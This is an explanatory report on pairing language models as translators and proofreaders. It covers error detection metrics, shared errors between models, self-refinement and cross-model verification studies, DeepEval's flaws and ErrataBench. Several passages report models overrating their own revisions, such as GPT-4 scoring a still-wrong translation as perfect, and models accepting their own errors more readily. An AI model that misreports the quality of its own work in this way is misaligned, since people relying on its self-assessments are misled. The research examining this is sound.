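Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If 90% of segments are faulty, a program that labels everything faulty is right 90% of the time. The task instead uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes:

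MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *TN* are the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and *FP* and *FN* are the wrong ones. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A program that always gives the same answer also scores 0 by convention, and WMT26 includes one as a baseline. GPT-5.2's decisions on the Sinhala drafts score 0.22, which is better than guessing but weak.

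Proofreading can make a translation worse even when the MCC is positive. If the proofreader in the invented example changes only the segments it fixes or damages, its choices have an MCC of 0.42 in the first batch and 0.35 in the second. The scores are fairly similar, but the first batch gained 20 good segments and the second lost 40.

Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the programme for the conference, held in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. It lists the overview of the evaluation tasks with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The overview also covers marking errors and scoring translations, so the subtitle doesn't establish how well compact models recognise error-free text.

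To decide which drafts to proofread, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each segment without listing its errors, then turned the scores into labels with a cut-off. A high cut-off sends more good drafts to the proofreader, while a low one lets more errors through. They looked for a prompt and model whose MCC stayed fairly steady as the cut-off moved, even if another combination had a higher maximum. WMT26 used a new annotation method, so a cut-off tuned on older data might no longer be the best one.

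The other entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), needs no numerical cut-off. It prompted GPT-4.1 mini to check fluency, accuracy and consistency separately, and labelled a segment error-free only if no reported error remained after the checks. The consistency check covers the whole translated document, for example to see whether a person's name changes halfway through, but it altered only 0.7% of the error-free labels.

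With several checks, one false alarm is enough to send a good draft for correction. If three checks each wrongly flagged 5% of good segments, independently of one another, together they would flag about 14%. Kim and colleagues found that the consistency check sometimes flagged normal grammatical endings on a repeated term, and that in early tests the other two treated "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts as errors. The team discarded the mildest consistency errors and changed the other checks to ignore hesitations.

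In a translator-proofreader pipeline, the best cut-off for sending segments to the proofreader also depends on which proofreader is used. The break-even formula applies to a single segment if *p* is the chance that it contains an error. The proofreader in the invented example should receive any segment with more than a one-in-six chance of containing an error, even though most segments near that limit are fine. A worse proofreader, which fixes a quarter of faulty segments and damages a fifth of good ones, should receive only those with at least a 44% chance. A judge's score isn't a probability, so a developer would need people to check a sample to find out which scores correspond to those chances.

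## Is another model a better proofreader than the translator itself?

The simplest proofreader is the model that produced the translation, since it needs only another prompt. But if that model misinterpreted an idiom while drafting, it will probably do so again while checking. The draft also consists of words to which the model gave a high probability, and it will often give them a high probability again. Another model may interpret the idiom correctly, and its probabilities didn't determine the draft's wording.

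However, a different model may be weaker in the languages involved, so it may miss more errors and damage more good text. It may also have learned some of the same mistakes as the translator, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose a translator makes an error in 10% of segments, and a proofreader fixes 60% of the errors without introducing new ones. If the proofreader is equally likely to catch each error, 4% of segments still contain errors. Now suppose that half of the errors are ones that neither model can detect. Those remain in 5% of segments. The proofreader fixes 60% of the other errors, which leaves errors in another 2% of segments, so 7% are still wrong.

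In general, if *e* is the translator's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the proofreader can't see, and *c* the share of visible errors that it fixes, then

remaining errors = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

More passes don't remove shared errors. If half the errors are shared, a second pass at the same rate would cut the 7% only to 5.8%, and no number of passes could bring it below 5%. If none are shared, a second pass would cut the 4% to 1.6%.

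A weaker proofreader can therefore be the better choice if it shares fewer of the translator's errors. If it shares only 20% of them and fixes half of the visible ones, 6% of segments stay wrong, which is better than the 7% above. If it fixes only 30% of the visible ones, 7.6% stay wrong, which is worse.

Experiments often don't separate a proofreader's strength from its independence from the translator. A fairer test has several models correct both their own drafts and each other's, so that differences in strength cancel out.

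### Asking the translator to try again

The first test of a second model should be whether it improves a translation more than the translator can by revising its own draft. *Translating Step-by-Step* (Briakou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design from Google in which Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the stages of a human translator's work. The researchers prompted the model to explain phrases that don't translate word for word, write a draft, make the draft more fluent, and proofread the result. They had it proofread in a new conversation because studies of human translators suggest that proofreading benefits from a fresh look after a break.

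On WMT's 2024 test, the average error score on MetricX-23, where lower is better, was 3.04 for direct translation. It fell to 2.58 after research and drafting, 2.24 after the fluency stage and 2.20 after proofreading. Revision clearly helped on this metric, though there was no human evaluation. Proofreading in a fresh conversation lowered the score by only 0.04, perhaps because the earlier stages had left little to fix.

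In one text, a post about making miniature figures, "cheeked up" meant giving a figure fuller cheeks. The direct Chinese translation described the figure as blushing, and even the human reference translated the phrase as "talking nonsense". The step-by-step version got it right. But in another text, the fluency stage added "touching the bruise", which has no basis in the source.

*Please Translate Again* (Wu, Aycock and Monz, 2025) tested whether the human-like stages matter by replacing them with a plain request to translate the text again "to make it better", repeated three times in one conversation. The test covered eight target languages and used 960 English segments, which were also joined into 221 short documents. The table gives average COMET-22 scores.

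| Model and text | First translation | Second | Fourth | Step-by-step method, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, segments | 83.11 | 84.16 | 84.15 | 84.09 |
| GPT-4o mini, documents | 81.67 | 83.76 | 84.19 | 83.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, segments | 84.44 | 84.32 | 83.46 | 84.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, documents | 83.35 | 84.89 | 84.67 | 84.93 |

With GPT-4o mini, the plain request worked better than the elaborate method. With Gemini, a single repeat did about as well. The gain was larger for documents than for single segments, and most of it came from the second attempt.

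Gemini's segments lost almost a point by the fourth version, but the average MetricX-23 error score improved from 2.78 to 2.33 with the second version and then stayed there. The later versions may have been worse, or they may just have moved away from the wording of the references.

Wu and colleagues recommend the plain request as a baseline for future work. It would supply the comparison missing from the Welocalize test.

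When a model revises its own draft, it seems to come closer to rewriting the whole text than to finding and fixing weak spots as a human proofreader would. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) compared the probability that DeepSeek-V3 gave each word of its drafts with the words it later changed. The model changed 21% to 25% of the words, but it was no more likely to change improbable words than probable ones. As predictors of the changes, the probabilities scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The other models in the study behaved the same way.

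### Models that overrate their own revisions

Repeated revision works only if something can tell a better version from a worse one. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the translator can do this itself. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated 100 sentences from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. For ten rounds, each model marked the errors in its own translation, calculated a score from 0 (perfect) to −25, and revised the text. It kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher.

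Self-bias, in this study, is the average gap between the model's score and the true one:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

Most of the tests used a neural metric in place of the true score, but a human annotator also scored a sample of 50 Yoruba examples. By the annotator's scores, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 over the ten rounds, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations did not measurably improve.

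One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. In GPT-4's translation, "four rats without diabetes" had developed the disease. The annotator and GPT-4 both scored this translation −11. After two revisions, it still had four rats developing diabetes. The annotator again scored it −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

Some of this growth would probably occur with any scorer that makes mistakes, including a second model, because a rule that keeps a version whenever its score goes up will collect versions whose scores are too high. Xu and colleagues didn't have one language model score another's revisions, so their experiment can't show whether a second model would have done better.

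Outside feedback from InstructScore, a model trained to mark translation errors, improved quality for all three models tested. With its help, GPT-4 produced the translation "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic." GPT-4 could therefore repair errors it had failed to find. But InstructScore had access to the reference translation, which an ordinary proofreader doesn't have.

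Another experiment suggests that the bias depends partly on style. Three models paraphrased another system's translations without being told to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but all three models' scores became more generous relative to the true quality. A second model that rewrites a draft in its own style could overrate its changes for the same reason.

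### Changing the proofreader

Later work on self-refinement separated finding errors from fixing them. In *TEaR* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "translate, estimate, refine", one model does all three jobs. After drafting a translation, it lists the draft's errors using a prompt based on GEMBA-MQM. If it finds any, it uses the list to revise the draft; otherwise, it leaves the draft unchanged.

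With GPT-4o mini, this raised COMETKiwi by an average of 0.38 points on a 100-point scale for translation into English and 0.20 for translation out of English. These gains are small, but the method leaves many drafts unchanged, which reduces the risk of over-editing. From English to Chinese, it changed only 693 of 2,037 drafts, while the prompt that Raunak and colleagues had used, in which the model suggests improvements and then makes them, changed 1,694.

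Feng and colleagues also replaced the model's own list of errors with marks from xCOMET. For English-to-Chinese translation, the COMETKiwi score rose from 82.07 to 82.27 with xCOMET's marks and to 82.33 with the model's own list. The average MQM penalty fell from 3.70 to 3.61 with xCOMET's marks and to 3.18 with the model's own list. The MQM comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 Turbo calculated the penalties with the GEMBA-MQM method, on which TEaR's own prompt is based. TEaR therefore had an advantage in removing the kinds of error that GEMBA-MQM tends to flag.

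An earlier preprint of the same paper contains a fairer test of a second model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 translate 200 segments in each of four language pairs and list the errors in their own drafts. Each model then corrected the faulty drafts from all three, using the same error lists. The table shows the average gain in COMET over the four language pairs.

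| Translator | GPT-3.5 Turbo corrects | Gemini Pro corrects | Claude 2 corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.75 | +0.24 | +0.55 |
| Gemini Pro | +3.93 | +1.80 | +2.51 |
| Claude 2 | +2.93 | +2.78 | +2.54 |

Drafts gained 1.69 points on average when their own translator corrected them and 2.16 when another model did. Both averages weight every model equally as translator and as proofreader, so the comparison controls for model strength. Correction by another model did better in three of the four language pairs, while self-correction was slightly ahead in English to German.

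The proofreader's strength mattered more than which model wrote the draft. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best proofreader for all three sets of drafts, including its own, and its average gain was 0.93 points higher than Gemini Pro's. A developer choosing among these models would have done well to use GPT-3.5 Turbo to proofread every draft.

A model other than the translator was the best proofreader in 9 of the 12 combinations of translator and language pair. Chance alone would give 8 on average, because two of the three candidates in each combination were not the translator.

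The test may also understate the value of a second model. The translator had already written the list of errors, so the experiment mostly compares how well the models fix known errors, and a second model had little chance to find ones the translator had missed. The Amazon experiment did use a separate evaluator, but it didn't hold the proofreader's strength constant.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

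Shared errors are easiest to count in multiple-choice tests, where it is clear whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

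The 60% can't be used directly as *s* in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a proofreader would also fail on half of the segments the translator got wrong, and would make the same mistake in 60% of those, it would share 30% of the translator's errors and probably approve them. In another 20%, it might object but replace the error with a different one.

Choosing a model from another company helps, though not always by much. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines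 AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models using a different measure of similarity.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Pairing these two would give a developer almost no independent check.

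Many models share some of the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. A few of these questions may have errors in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

Newer models still have this problem. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

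Shared errors are harder to identify in translation than in multiple-choice tests, because two models can misread an idiom in the same way but word the mistake differently, or choose different words that are both correct. The multiple-choice results make shared errors in translation likely, but they don't give a value of *s* for any particular translator and proofreader.

### Evidence from mathematics and code

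Problems with definite answers make it easier to see when a check succeeds. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to give themselves, but it found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback.

More recent results are better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 methods of self-correction on reasoning, mathematics and code. On three hard sets of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking its own answers fixed 40.8% of the wrong ones and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. With a method that also looked up outside evidence, it fixed 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong.

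Under the break-even formula for proofreading, self-checking at those rates helps if more than about 16% of the first answers are wrong, and checking with outside evidence helps if more than about 9% are. In code, one self-checking method raised the average success rate across models by 4 percentage points, and another lowered it by 5. Models trained for reasoning gained little from any of the methods, possibly because they already check their work while answering.

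Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking directly with checking by other models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. One model solved a problem and another, the verifier, accepted or rejected the answer. The verifier didn't correct anything. Its value lies in filtering:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

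Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. A verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. If the verifier had accepted 24 of the wrong answers instead, only 69% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 9 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of models from other families. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. The same verifiers appear in all three conditions, so their strength is constant, but the difficulty of their task varies. A model that solves 95% of problems can gain at most 5 points from checking itself, while a weaker model's answers leave far more room for improvement.

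The rate at which verifiers accepted wrong answers doesn't have that ceiling, and it supports the same conclusion. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, but those from other families slightly less often. If the same holds in translation, the strongest translators would have the most to gain from a check by a model from another family.

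Lu and colleagues also searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Qwen3 used them in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek's reasoning models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A translator that already reviews its work while drafting may find little more to correct in another pass.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, using medical questions about images. Every model checked answers from every model, including its own, without knowing which one had written them. The analysis covered only wrong answers and adjusted for how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each model's errors were, and which set of questions they came from. Models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Since authorship was hidden, the mistake that led a model to a wrong answer probably also made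 that answer look right when the model checked it.

Several outside models may work better than one. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several candidate answers to each problem, and a panel of models from other families chose better answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. But this compares a group with a single model, so the gain could come from the number of checkers as well as from their independence. A translation team could separate the two effects by having the translating model check its work as many times as the panel has members.

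## What can these pairings reveal about each model's abilities?

Having two models take turns translating and proofreading seems a natural way to find out which is better at each task. Li, Li and Liu (2023) proposed such a test, DeepEval, in *Beyond Static Datasets*. One model translates and another proofreads, then they swap roles, and a judge scores both from 1 to 10.

The published scores are weak evidence of how well a model translates or proofreads. The differences between models are tiny, and a model's score as a translator depended on which model proofread its drafts. More recent experiments show how to design a better test.

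### Swapping roles

Li and colleagues argued that ordinary benchmarks test a model in only one role, while people use the same model to write text and to revise it. They said a sound test must be fair and stable. To make it fair, the models must be anonymous and receive messages at the same time, so that none can exploit a partner's known weakness or get information early. To make it stable, the evaluator must repeat the task in independent runs until the scores settle.

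The translator's prompt contains the source text and the names of the two languages. The proofreader's prompt adds the draft, with instructions to polish it, make it more accurate and return only the new text. The judge then rates what its prompt calls the dialogue between the two models. It has to consider whether the draft has the same meaning as the source and whether the proofreader's version is more accurate. It returns a score and an explanation for each model. The judge's prompt contains no reference translation and doesn't define the scores.

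A model's ability in a role is its average score over the runs in which it held that role:

role average = sum of the model's scores in that role / number of runs in that role

For example, ChatGPT's English-to-French drafts scored 7.90 with one proofreader and 8.09 with another, so its average as a French translator is 8.00.

The test used paragraphs from a collection of translated talks. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Claude 2, all long out of date.

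| Language pair | Role | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Translator | 8.27 | 8.22 | 8.14 |
| German to English | Proofreader | 9.27 | 9.25 | 9.21 |
| English to French | Translator | 8.04 | 8.00 | 7.87 |
| English to French | Proofreader | 9.14 | 9.08 | 9.00 |
| English to Chinese | Translator | 7.83 | 7.93 | 7.78 |
| English to Chinese | Proofreader | 8.98 | 9.09 | 9.03 |

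Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was best at both jobs in the first two language pairs and ChatGPT was best at both in Chinese. They point out that ChatGPT also won a game in which players take turns naming Chinese idioms, each starting with the last character of the one before. But the players averaged only about one successful idiom per game, so the win adds little evidence to the translation results.

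### Small differences and an unnamed judge

The proofreaders' average scores for German-to-English translation range only from 9.21 to 9.27. A judge could produce that gap by giving one model one extra point on 6 of every 100 paragraphs. Li and colleagues report neither margins of error nor the number of paragraphs. They ran one of their other tasks, an investment game, ten times, but they don't say how many times they ran the translation task. Readers therefore can't tell whether the translation scores would stay about the same if the test were repeated.

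The paper also never names the judge or compares its scores with human ratings. If the judge was GPT-4, self-preference could explain some of GPT-4's lead. The judge may also have been bad at telling proofreaders apart, since all 18 proofreader scores in the three language pairs fall between 8.95 and 9.28.

A proofreader can fix one sentence and damage another, and a single score can't describe both. In one published example, a speaker giving a talk about computer games jokes that leaving the stage won't earn "+1 speaking" or "+20 crazy idea", as it might in a game. ChatGPT's Chinese draft got the joke right but included a clumsy, literal phrase about having collaborators at our fingertips. GPT-4 made that phrase natural, but it also changed the joke so that crazy ideas became the reason for earning points instead of the stat that goes up.

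### The same translator with two different scores

The full results for French show a more serious problem.

| Translator | Proofreader | Translator's score | Proofreader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 8.02 | 9.01 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 2 | 8.07 | 9.01 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 7.90 | 9.15 |
| ChatGPT | Claude 2 | 8.09 | 8.98 |
| Claude 2 | GPT-4 | 7.84 | 9.12 |
| Claude 2 | ChatGPT | 7.89 | 9.15 |

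The translator finishes before the proofreader starts, so the choice of proofreader can't affect the draft's quality. Yet ChatGPT's drafts scored 7.90 when GPT-4 proofread them and 8.09 when Claude 2 did. This 0.19 gap is roughly four times the difference between GPT-4's and ChatGPT's scores as translators.

A contrast effect is one possible explanation. The judge sees both texts, and a good correction may draw its attention to faults in the draft that it would otherwise miss. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, found that a judge can rate the same text differently depending on what else it sees. Their judges rated answers to factual questions, with and without the simulated opinions of six other people. On one set of questions, four of the six judges tended to give lower ratings when all the opinions were correct and higher ratings when all were wrong, as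 a contrast effect would predict. One judge did the opposite, and one barely changed. An unnamed judge's ratings could therefore have shifted in either direction.

DeepEval's scores are ambiguous on this point. Across the three language pairs, two proofreaders worked on the same translator's drafts in nine cases. If contrast were the main cause, the drafts should score lower next to the better-rated correction. They scored lower in four cases and higher in four, and in the ninth the two corrections tied. Drafts did score lower with GPT-4 as the proofreader in five of six comparisons, but a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in nine.

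Chance could also explain the 0.19. Li and colleagues don't say whether ChatGPT translated each paragraph once or again for each partner, and models often word a translation differently the second time. Suppose that scores for single paragraphs have a standard deviation of 1 point and that the test has 200 paragraphs (both figures are invented). If the two sets of scores are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

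√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

A gap of at least 0.19 would then occur about 6% of the time, and at least one of nine such gaps would be that large about 40% of the time.

An evaluator can rule out the contrast effect by having the judge score each draft once, on its own, before it is proofread. Scoring the corrected text separately would also prevent the draft's score from influencing the proofreader's. In DeepEval, the judge gives both scores in one reply, with the translator's first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that seeing an earlier score compromises a judge's independence.

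### Each proofreader had different drafts

In DeepEval, no model proofread its own drafts, so each one corrected a different mix. GPT-4 corrected drafts by ChatGPT and Claude 2, while ChatGPT corrected drafts by GPT-4 and Claude 2.

In French, GPT-4 has a higher average proofreading score than ChatGPT (9.14 against 9.08), but ChatGPT scored slightly higher on Claude 2's drafts, the only ones both models corrected (9.15 against 9.12). ChatGPT's average is lower because the other drafts it corrected were GPT-4's, and neither model that corrected those scored above 9.01. GPT-4's French drafts had the highest average score, so they may have left less to improve, and the judge was instructed to reward improvement.

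Some models' errors are also harder to find than others'. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three identified the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than those of the other two. A checker may therefore look better than it is if it is never tested on its own work or its strongest competitor's.

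### The code-review version

Li and colleagues ran a parallel test in which one model wrote short Python programs and another reviewed them. They added Google's PaLM to the other three models. The reviewer commented on correctness, clarity and efficiency, and the programmer revised the code until the reviewer approved it. A judge then scored both models from 1 to 10.

In one example, PaLM had to add up Perrin numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the ones two and three places earlier. PaLM's program used the wrong rule, and GPT-4, as the reviewer, supplied the right one. The correction helps PaLM fix the code, but it also shows the judge what was wrong with the first attempt.

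The table shows the programmers' scores with each reviewer.

| Programmer | GPT-4 reviews | ChatGPT reviews | Claude 2 reviews | PaLM reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 8.96 | 8.97 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| ChatGPT | 8.57 | – | 8.94 | 9.04 | 8.85 |
| Claude 2 | 8.73 | 8.83 | – | 9.01 | 8.86 |
| PaLM | 8.20 | 8.96 | 8.78 | – | 8.65 |

GPT-4 had the highest average score as a reviewer (8.77), and all three of its partners got their lowest programming scores with it. PaLM had the lowest average (8.52), and all three of its partners got their highest programming scores with it. The reviewer can legitimately affect the programmer's score in this test, because the judge also considers how well the programmer responded to suggestions. But better reviews should lead to better programs, and so to higher scores. Scores were probably lower with GPT-4 because it pointed out faults that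 the judge would otherwise have missed.

This pattern gave GPT-4 an advantage as a programmer, since it was the only model that never had GPT-4 as its reviewer. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 0.12 points overall, but with only the two reviewers they shared, Claude 2 and PaLM, GPT-4 averages 8.98 and ChatGPT 8.99.

Li and colleagues concluded that coding and reviewing ability were highly consistent across the four models. They could have checked at least the coding ability without a judge, because the problems came from MBPP, a benchmark that includes tests for each program.

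### Giving every proofreader the same drafts

The simplest improvement is to have all the proofreaders correct the same drafts, as Wang and Wu did in the Amazon experiment. Differences in the results then can't come from one proofreader having easier drafts.

The tests by Marmonier and colleagues also used identical human drafts, and the results suggest that a model can get better at translating without getting better at proofreading. When Qwen3 32B reasoned before answering, the average error score fell from 6.645 to 6.254 for its translations but rose from 3.255 to 3.378 for its corrections. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern, while both Gemma 4 models improved at both tasks. Each average covers about 50,000 segments, so random variation probably doesn't explain the changes. However, reasoning may simply have led Qwen3 to edit more, which the metric tended to penalise.

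When proofreaders are given the same drafts, researchers can also compare what each one changed. The models changed between 87% and 99% of the human translations, while the human editors changed about 43%. The human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal translation than a free one, but every model tended to do the opposite. These tendencies were weak, but a judge that scores only the final text wouldn't detect them.

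### A grid of translators and proofreaders

Drafts from one source can't show whether a proofreader does better with some translators than with others. For that, every model must correct every model's drafts, including its own. The score of each finished translation then has four parts:

score = overall average + translator effect + proofreader effect + interaction

The translator effect is how much better or worse the results are when a given model writes the draft, averaged over all the proofreaders. The proofreader effect is the same measure for the model that corrects the draft, averaged over all the translators. The interaction is the difference that remains for a particular pairing after accounting for both effects, such as worse results when a model proofreads its own draft and misses its mistakes.

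Here is an invented grid for three models, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Translator | A proofreads | B proofreads | C proofreads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 87 | 82 | 84 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 79 | 71 | 76 |
| Average | 81 | 82 | 77 | 80 |

The overall average is 80. Model A is 4 points above that as a translator and 1 point above it as a proofreader, so we'd expect a score of 85 when A corrects its own drafts. The actual score is 83, so the interaction is −2. The interaction is also −2 when B or C corrects its own drafts, and +1 for each of the six pairings of different models. In this example, then, after accounting for general skill at translating and proofreading, a model scores 3 points lower when correcting its own drafts than when correcting another model's.

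If the evaluator leaves out the self-pairings, as DeepEval does, A and C both average (82 + 78) / 2 = 80 as proofreaders, although C is 4 points worse than A in the full grid. C seems better than it is because it no longer has to correct the worst drafts, which are its own.

Real scores also contain noise, which can't be distinguished from an interaction when each cell has only one score. The evaluator therefore needs many segments, the same ones in every cell, and preferably several runs. A statistical model can then estimate each segment's difficulty along with the other effects.

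*Verification Mirage* used this approach for checking wrong answers to medical questions. Each of six models judged the wrong answers from all six, producing 122,364 judgments. The statistical model had separate terms for how lenient each checker was, how convincing each answering model's errors were, and whether the two were the same model. It also allowed for differences between questions.

A checker that accepts another model's errors half the time would accept its own comparable errors about 70% to 90% of the time.

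A grid that contains only wrong answers can't show whether a model also favours its own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models did favour their own right answers, but the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. A translation test should likewise include drafts that need no correction.

### A complete grid for code

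Programs are easier to grade than translations because an evaluator can run them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and returned a final program. Hidden tests then determined whether that program worked, so the grade didn't depend on a judge who could be misled.

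The table shows how many of the 116 problems each combination solved.

| Writer | No review | Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5 made Claude Opus 4.7's drafts worse, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

Without review, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 23 more problems than GPT-5.5. After review, each model's drafts led to 202 solutions out of a possible 232 across the two reviewers, so the choice of writer no longer mattered on average. The results still depended on the reviewer, with 210 solutions after review by Claude Opus 4.7 and 194 after review by GPT-5.5.

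This happened partly because a reviewer could discard the draft. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program with a completely different one that failed. The final result therefore depends on how well the reviewer programs as well as how well it finds faults. Likewise, if a proofreader can retranslate the source, the result depends partly on how well it translates.

Counting fixes and damage separately gives a better picture of reviewing skill.

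| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failures but only 30% of its own. GPT-5.5 also fixed only 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, so the problems Claude Opus 4.7 failed were probably harder. Without all four pairings, Claude Opus 4.7's lower rate on its own failures could easily have been mistaken for a blind spot for its own errors.

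The interaction was small, with the models solving 204 problems in total when they reviewed their own drafts and 200 when they reviewed each other's. This is no evidence that a different model makes a better reviewer, but 116 problems and two models are too few to rule it out.

Not every fix required programming skill. At least once, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed a GPT-5.5 program just by removing formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading it. Xiang and colleagues suggest that future tests first ask the reviewer whether to intervene, since the reviewer in their tests always had to return a program.

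### Planting known errors

Another way to test a proofreader is to insert errors into good text and count how many it corrects. Every proofreader is then tested on the same errors, and the evaluator knows where they are. If the evaluator changes "We don't speak Italian" to "We don't speak Spanish" in a translation, a proofreader that restores "Italian" has clearly succeeded, and no judge is needed.

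ErrataBench applies this method to English text. Revise, a company that sells editing software, runs the benchmark and explains the method in *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* One model inserts small errors into novels, legal documents, technical manuals and other texts, and another model reviews each change before it goes into the test. The errors include typing mistakes, confused words, faulty grammar and awkward style.

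The proofreader has three turns to edit up to 2,000 words at a time, and its instructions don't include the number or type of errors. The benchmark counts an error as fixed if the proofreader restores the original wording. A judge (Claude Opus 4.6 in the published results) reviews only alternative wordings, to decide whether they are also correct.

Sapek's *The best AI model for proofreading (we tested them all)* reports autumn 2026 results for 54 models on about 99,000 words. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, fixing 96.5% of the planted errors, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 96.1%. On average, the models fixed about 92% of spelling and word-form errors but only 82% of errors in meaning, flow and style.

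The benchmark counts missed errors and wrong repairs separately, so it can show differences that a single score would hide. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 94.7% of the errors, missed 4.9% and repaired 0.4% incorrectly. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 2.3% and repaired about 1.2% incorrectly. An editor who checks every change might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while someone who accepts changes without reading them might prefer Claude Opus 5.5.

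Small differences in these rankings mean little. The six models that Sapek highlights are within 2 points of each other, and changing how much a single model reasons can shift its score by more than that. Claude Opus 5 fixed 95.7% of errors with a little reasoning and 86.5% with none. Revise also notes that larger pieces of text and fewer turns favour models that reason less, so different settings could change the order.

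The main gap in ErrataBench is its measurement of over-editing. Sapek acknowledges that the results don't measure every unwanted change elsewhere in a document. In the break-even formula, the benchmark measures how often a proofreader fixes faulty text (*f*) but not how often it damages good text (*d*). A proofreader that fixes 96% of faulty segments and damages 5% of good ones would make a translation worse if fewer than about one segment in twenty was faulty. Revise has a commercial interest in showing that AI proofreading works, but it has published its code and data, so other researchers could add a measurement of *d*.

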